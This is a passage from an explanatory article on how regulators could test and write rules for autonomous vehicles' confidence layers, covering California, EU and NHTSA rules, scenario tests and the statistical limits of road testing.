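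One California rule would conflict with a confidence layer that can only stop the car. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave, including any that have stopped there because of low confidence. Since July 1, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

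The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. On July 30, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), NHTSA said it was accelerating work on the first ones. It will fund a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on subjects such as remote assistance and behavior after a crash, and is taking comments until July 2027. Meanwhile, it can investigate unsafe driving software as a defect and oversee recalls, as it noted in its proposal to change the brake rules.

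### Testing a car without seeing its software

A commentary in Streetsblog USA proposes that the federal standards cover what a robotaxi does when its confidence drops. Manufacturers would identify dangerous situations in which the ordinary rules stop working, such as a police officer overriding a traffic light, and show how the car responds to each. Regulators would need evidence that the car recognizes the situation, takes a safe default action and lets authorized people intervene, but they would not need every line of software.

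The proposal is sensible, but "when its confidence drops" is a poor way to define the test. An overconfident car might misread the officer without any drop in confidence, and so never enter the test. The tester should instead choose the situation and watch what the car does. A separate test could use a manufacturer-supplied switch that makes the software act as if confidence were low. That would test the fallback, but not whether the confidence signal works.

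The EU's valet parking tests already follow the first approach. The tester puts the smallest object the car is supposed to detect in its path, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The car has to stop, and when the tester removes the object, it has to continue. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Similar tests on public-road vehicles could look like this:

| What the tester does | Response to look for | Weakness it could expose |
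|---|---|---|
| Half-hides a dummy beside the lane, then puts it behind a fence | Car slows for the first and not the second | Gate reacts to doubt that doesn't affect the path |
| Covers part of one sensor with dirt | Car slows, or stops somewhere safe | Software doesn't notice that its view is worse |
| Has an officer stop the car, then blocks the car's view of the officer | Car stays where it is | Car resumes because the road looks clear |
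| Delays every answer from remote staff by ten minutes | Car gets out of the way if it safely can | Fallback depends on a quick reply |

None of these tests would show whether the car used a merged signal or a simple rule. A regulator concerned with outcomes does not need to know this, but the company's engineers do. Testers would also have to vary the details of each scenario, because a manufacturer could tune its software to a published one.

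A car that passes 20 independent runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It takes 59 clean runs to lower that limit to 5 percent and 299 to lower it to 1 percent. Physical track tests can therefore expose a bad response fairly quickly, but they can't show that failures are very rare.

### Evidence for the signal itself

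A company that relies on a confidence layer in its safety case has to prove that the car behaves well and that the layer itself works. It needs calibration results for each important condition in the operational design domain, because good average calibration can hide serious overconfidence in fog. It also needs the rates of missed hazards and needless interventions at the threshold it actually uses. Finally, it should run the same closed-loop routes with the layer on and off, keeping the other safety checks active both times. Otherwise, the company may credit the layer with preventing crashes that the emergency brakes would have prevented anyway.

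Road testing is much better at measuring how often the gate intervenes needlessly than how often it catches real hazards. At an average of 25 mph, one of California's 50,000-mile test phases takes 2,000 hours of driving. If the gate stopped the car needlessly once every 20 hours, the company would see about 100 examples. But in the earlier example, a hazard that only the gate could catch came up once every 278 hours, so the same testing would produce about seven. Even if the gate caught all seven, it could still be missing a third of such hazards. The company would have to get the rest of its evidence from simulation and staged tests, and show that the hazards in them resemble those on real roads.

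Regulators can also measure warning signs in ordinary driving without examining the car's software. A European Commission paper from October 2026 (summarized by GlobalAutoRegs) tested such indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead had a ranking score of 0.88 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.83. These measures could show whether a car with a confidence layer keeps getting into dangerous positions. They are little help in detecting a car that avoids danger by stopping in the road, so a regulator would also need to count immobilized vehicles.

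### The case against writing the layer into law

A company could easily satisfy a legal requirement for a confidence layer with a useless one. It could compute $u$ from three poorly calibrated scores and set $\tau$ so high that the gate almost never acts. To prevent this, the law would have to specify how well the signal must perform, and most of the law's effect would then come from that performance requirement.

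A fixed legal confidence threshold would be no better. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be stated in objective terms, but a confidence of 0.8 can mean different things in two companies' software. A regulator could require both companies to calibrate their scores to the same event, such as a collision in the next three seconds, but that would rule out designs that estimate something else or handle uncertainty without producing such a score. A rule requiring separate signals from perception, prediction and planning would not suit end-to-end planners well.

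The brake rules show how a design requirement can outlast its purpose. The US standard for car brakes dates from 1995, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and it requires a pedal even in a car that no person will drive. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed removing that requirement for such cars while keeping the same stopping distances. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Transport Topics that the aim was to keep the performance requirements but "get rid of the design-restricting elements". The confidence layer is a much newer idea than the brake pedal, and the closed-loop evidence for it is weak, so regulators have even less reason to require a particular design now.

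The best argument for requiring specific safeguards is that outcomes are hard to test when dangerous events are rare. A regulator can check whether a car has a safeguard before anyone is hurt, but it might take years of driving to learn from outcomes that the safeguard was missing. EU law already prescribes parts of the design for this kind of reason. For example, if a company relies on remote operators, the car must have cameras that show them its interior and surroundings. The same reasoning could support requiring an independent monitor, but it doesn't favor a merged score over separate checks.

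Regulators could ask for better records without choosing between a confidence layer and local checks. EU rules already call for the reason behind each emergency stop, and a more detailed rule could also require the readings that led to it. A company with a confidence layer would record $u$ and the values used to calculate it, while a company with local checks would record which check acted and what it measured. Investigators could then compare those readings with what was on the road.
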